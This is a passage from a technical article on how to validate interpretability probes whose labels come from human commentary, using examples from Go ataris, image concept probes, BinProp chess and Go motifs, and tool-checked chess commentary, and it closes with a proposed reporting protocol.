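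The same study allows a rough comparison of salient and dull ataris. The model recognised 72.7% of ataris in the original positions, where the opponent has to answer, and 59.0% in 500 other positions, where the opponent does better by giving up the stones and playing elsewhere. The difference fits an effect of salience, though the two sets of positions weren't matched. But recognition fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more, the opposite of what we would expect from salience, since a threat to a large group usually matters more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble tracking the liberties of large groups.

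In these pairs, moving the stone removes the threat but also lowers the candidate move's average win rate from 48.0% to 4.6%. A probe that tracked only the value of the move could therefore pass this test. Pairs built from the less valuable ataris would better separate the threat's presence from the move's value, because those moves already have an average win rate of 3.8%, and removing the threat could hardly lower it.

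The model's 9,398 training examples came from the Go Teaching Ladder reviews, but a rule-based program supplied the Go terms, and the reviewers' comments were a separate output. Leaving an atari out of a comment therefore did not make its label negative. Human commentary could still have contributed to the model's failure, because all the examples came from moves that reviewers had commented on, and the model learned both outputs together. Other possible causes are the original model, the fine-tuning settings and the difficulty of counting liberties. Chen and colleagues tested only one trained model, and they acknowledge that they can't determine the effect of the terminology labels.

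A researcher could isolate the effect of commentary by training two copies of the model on the same positions, one with terms found in the comments and one with terms from the rule, and testing both on the same pairs. The researcher could also run a probe on each copy's activations, since a model may represent an atari that is missing from its written answer.

### Keeping the concept and changing the background

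Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried the reverse for photographs, keeping the object and replacing the background with a random image that didn't contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, so the probes that were least accurate on the original photographs were the most accurate on the altered ones. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop.

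Only 16% of the ordinary probes' positive evidence came from the area the object occupied, so ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether a probe has found the intended concept.

Accuracy can also mislead researchers choosing a layer. Concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers. But in several late layers, moving the activations towards "dog" didn't raise the network's scores for dog breeds noticeably more than those for other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend testing alignment directly when choosing a layer, though they haven't yet measured systematically how it varies with depth.

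### Explanations turned into programs

A program can test an explanation against many boards if the explanation is precise enough to be written as code. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) does this for explanations of why one move is better than another. Each explanation is turned into one or more motifs, which are short Python functions that return true or false for a board. A good motif should return true in positions where the player has kept the advantage and false where the advantage is gone.

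They tested each motif on three groups of eight boards that the language model hadn't seen:

- boards that follow the best move and keep the advantage
- boards that follow a weaker move
- "nearby negatives", which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake

A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of the nearby negatives, so it described an incidental detail.

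Their method, BinProp, has a language model propose motifs one at a time. BinProp keeps a motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless it overlaps too much with a better motif. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best fit a few example boards. The table compares BinProp with other methods on 100 chess positions. All the methods use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

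| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written plans based on engine lines | 2.4% |
| The same, with example boards and repairs to faulty code | 2.8% |
| Asking the model directly for motifs | 3.1% |
| Kim and colleagues' concept-guided commentary | 5.1% |
| BinProp | 29.6% |

The comparison puts methods that produce prose at a disadvantage, because a language model first has to translate their text into code. For the concept-guided commentary, the code also had to pass two further checks that it kept the text's meaning, and a commentary with no approved function scored zero.

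BinProp also did better than direct prompting with all eight models the researchers tested, in both games.

| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
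| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |

All these scores are low. A function that tossed a coin for each board would average about 35%, since its accuracy on each group would be near 50%. Real motifs do worse because they often return the same answer on every similar board, so they score zero on at least one group. The scores help compare methods, but they don't show that the motifs reliably identify why a move is good. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5–70.9%.

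The motifs are useful for probing because a function checks every board and never omits a case because it is obvious. But a motif's score measures how well it tracks an advantage, not how accurately the code detects what the motif is named for. A function could detect a pair of bishops perfectly and still score zero if both sides of the comparison had one. Before using a motif as a presence label, a researcher would have to compare its output with the judgments of strong players.

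### What a rule leaves out of a vague term

A vague idea can be coded in more than one reasonable way. Among the Go motifs, Kimi-K3's rule estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, while Opus 5's rule for a lead in area combines local majorities at two scales. These rules can disagree about who is ahead, and a probe could score well on one and badly on the other. In chess, one of GLM-5.2's motifs counts material only on the squares from c3 to f6, which few players would recognise as a concept.

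A rule also needs a cut-off where players see a matter of degree, gives one answer even where experts disagree, and doesn't cover circumstances that its author didn't think of. These limitations are acceptable if the researcher names the label after the rule. "Four stones in an unbroken row" describes what a program finds, whereas "wall" suggests that it finds whatever players mean by the word.

The system in *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) splits chess commentary into small claims, and GPT-5.4 checks each one with more than 15 tools, such as one that lists the squares a piece attacks. GPT-5.4 can use that tool to check the claim that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4. The system leaves purely strategic claims out of its accuracy score because no tool can verify them.

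Even the checkable claims require some judgement, since a language model has to choose the tools and interpret their output. Four strong players were confident that 29 of the claims were wrong. GPT-5.4 missed 21% of these with the tools and 48% without them.

A commentator with accurate facts can also leave things out. When GPT-5.4 wrote the commentary itself, access to tools reduced its errors from 22.0% to 9.2% of checkable statements, but it still covered only about 44% of the points experts had made about the same moves. Pooling the best commentary for each position across all the models and settings raised coverage to 83.1%, so different models left out different things. The experts' points are also mentions, taken from books and annotated games, so they omit whatever the experts thought too obvious to write.

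For "thickness" or "sente", the best available presence label is probably the judgement of several strong players who look at the board without reading the review. Their level of agreement limits how precisely anyone can say what a probe has found.

### A reporting protocol

A study that trains probes on human text should report four things. The last column shows what each would be for the detector that fires only on contested ataris.

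| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label source | Who or what produced the training and test labels, the exact rule or question, and how silence was treated | Keyword search for "atari" in reviews, with unmentioned positions as negatives |
| Audited mention rate | The rate overall and for salient and dull cases, with the sampling method, error margins and annotator agreement | 25% overall, 80% for contested ataris, 7% for quiet ones |
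| Both AUCs | The probe's AUC on mention labels and on presence labels, for the same inputs and layer | 0.89 for mention, 0.63 for presence |
| Unmentioned cases | The AUC for present but unmentioned inputs against absent ones, with the number of each | 0.53 |

The researcher must audit a random sample or weight the results to represent the full collection. Annotators shouldn't see the original text, since a comment about an atari would prompt them to look for one. An audit of 300 Go positions whose comments don't mention atari would contain about 100 ataris, enough to estimate the last AUC to within about 0.07. Researchers can also report an AUC corrected by formula, but it can't replace the presence AUC.

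If nobody can label presence, the study can still report the label source and the AUC on mention labels. It should then describe the probe as predicting what people write.
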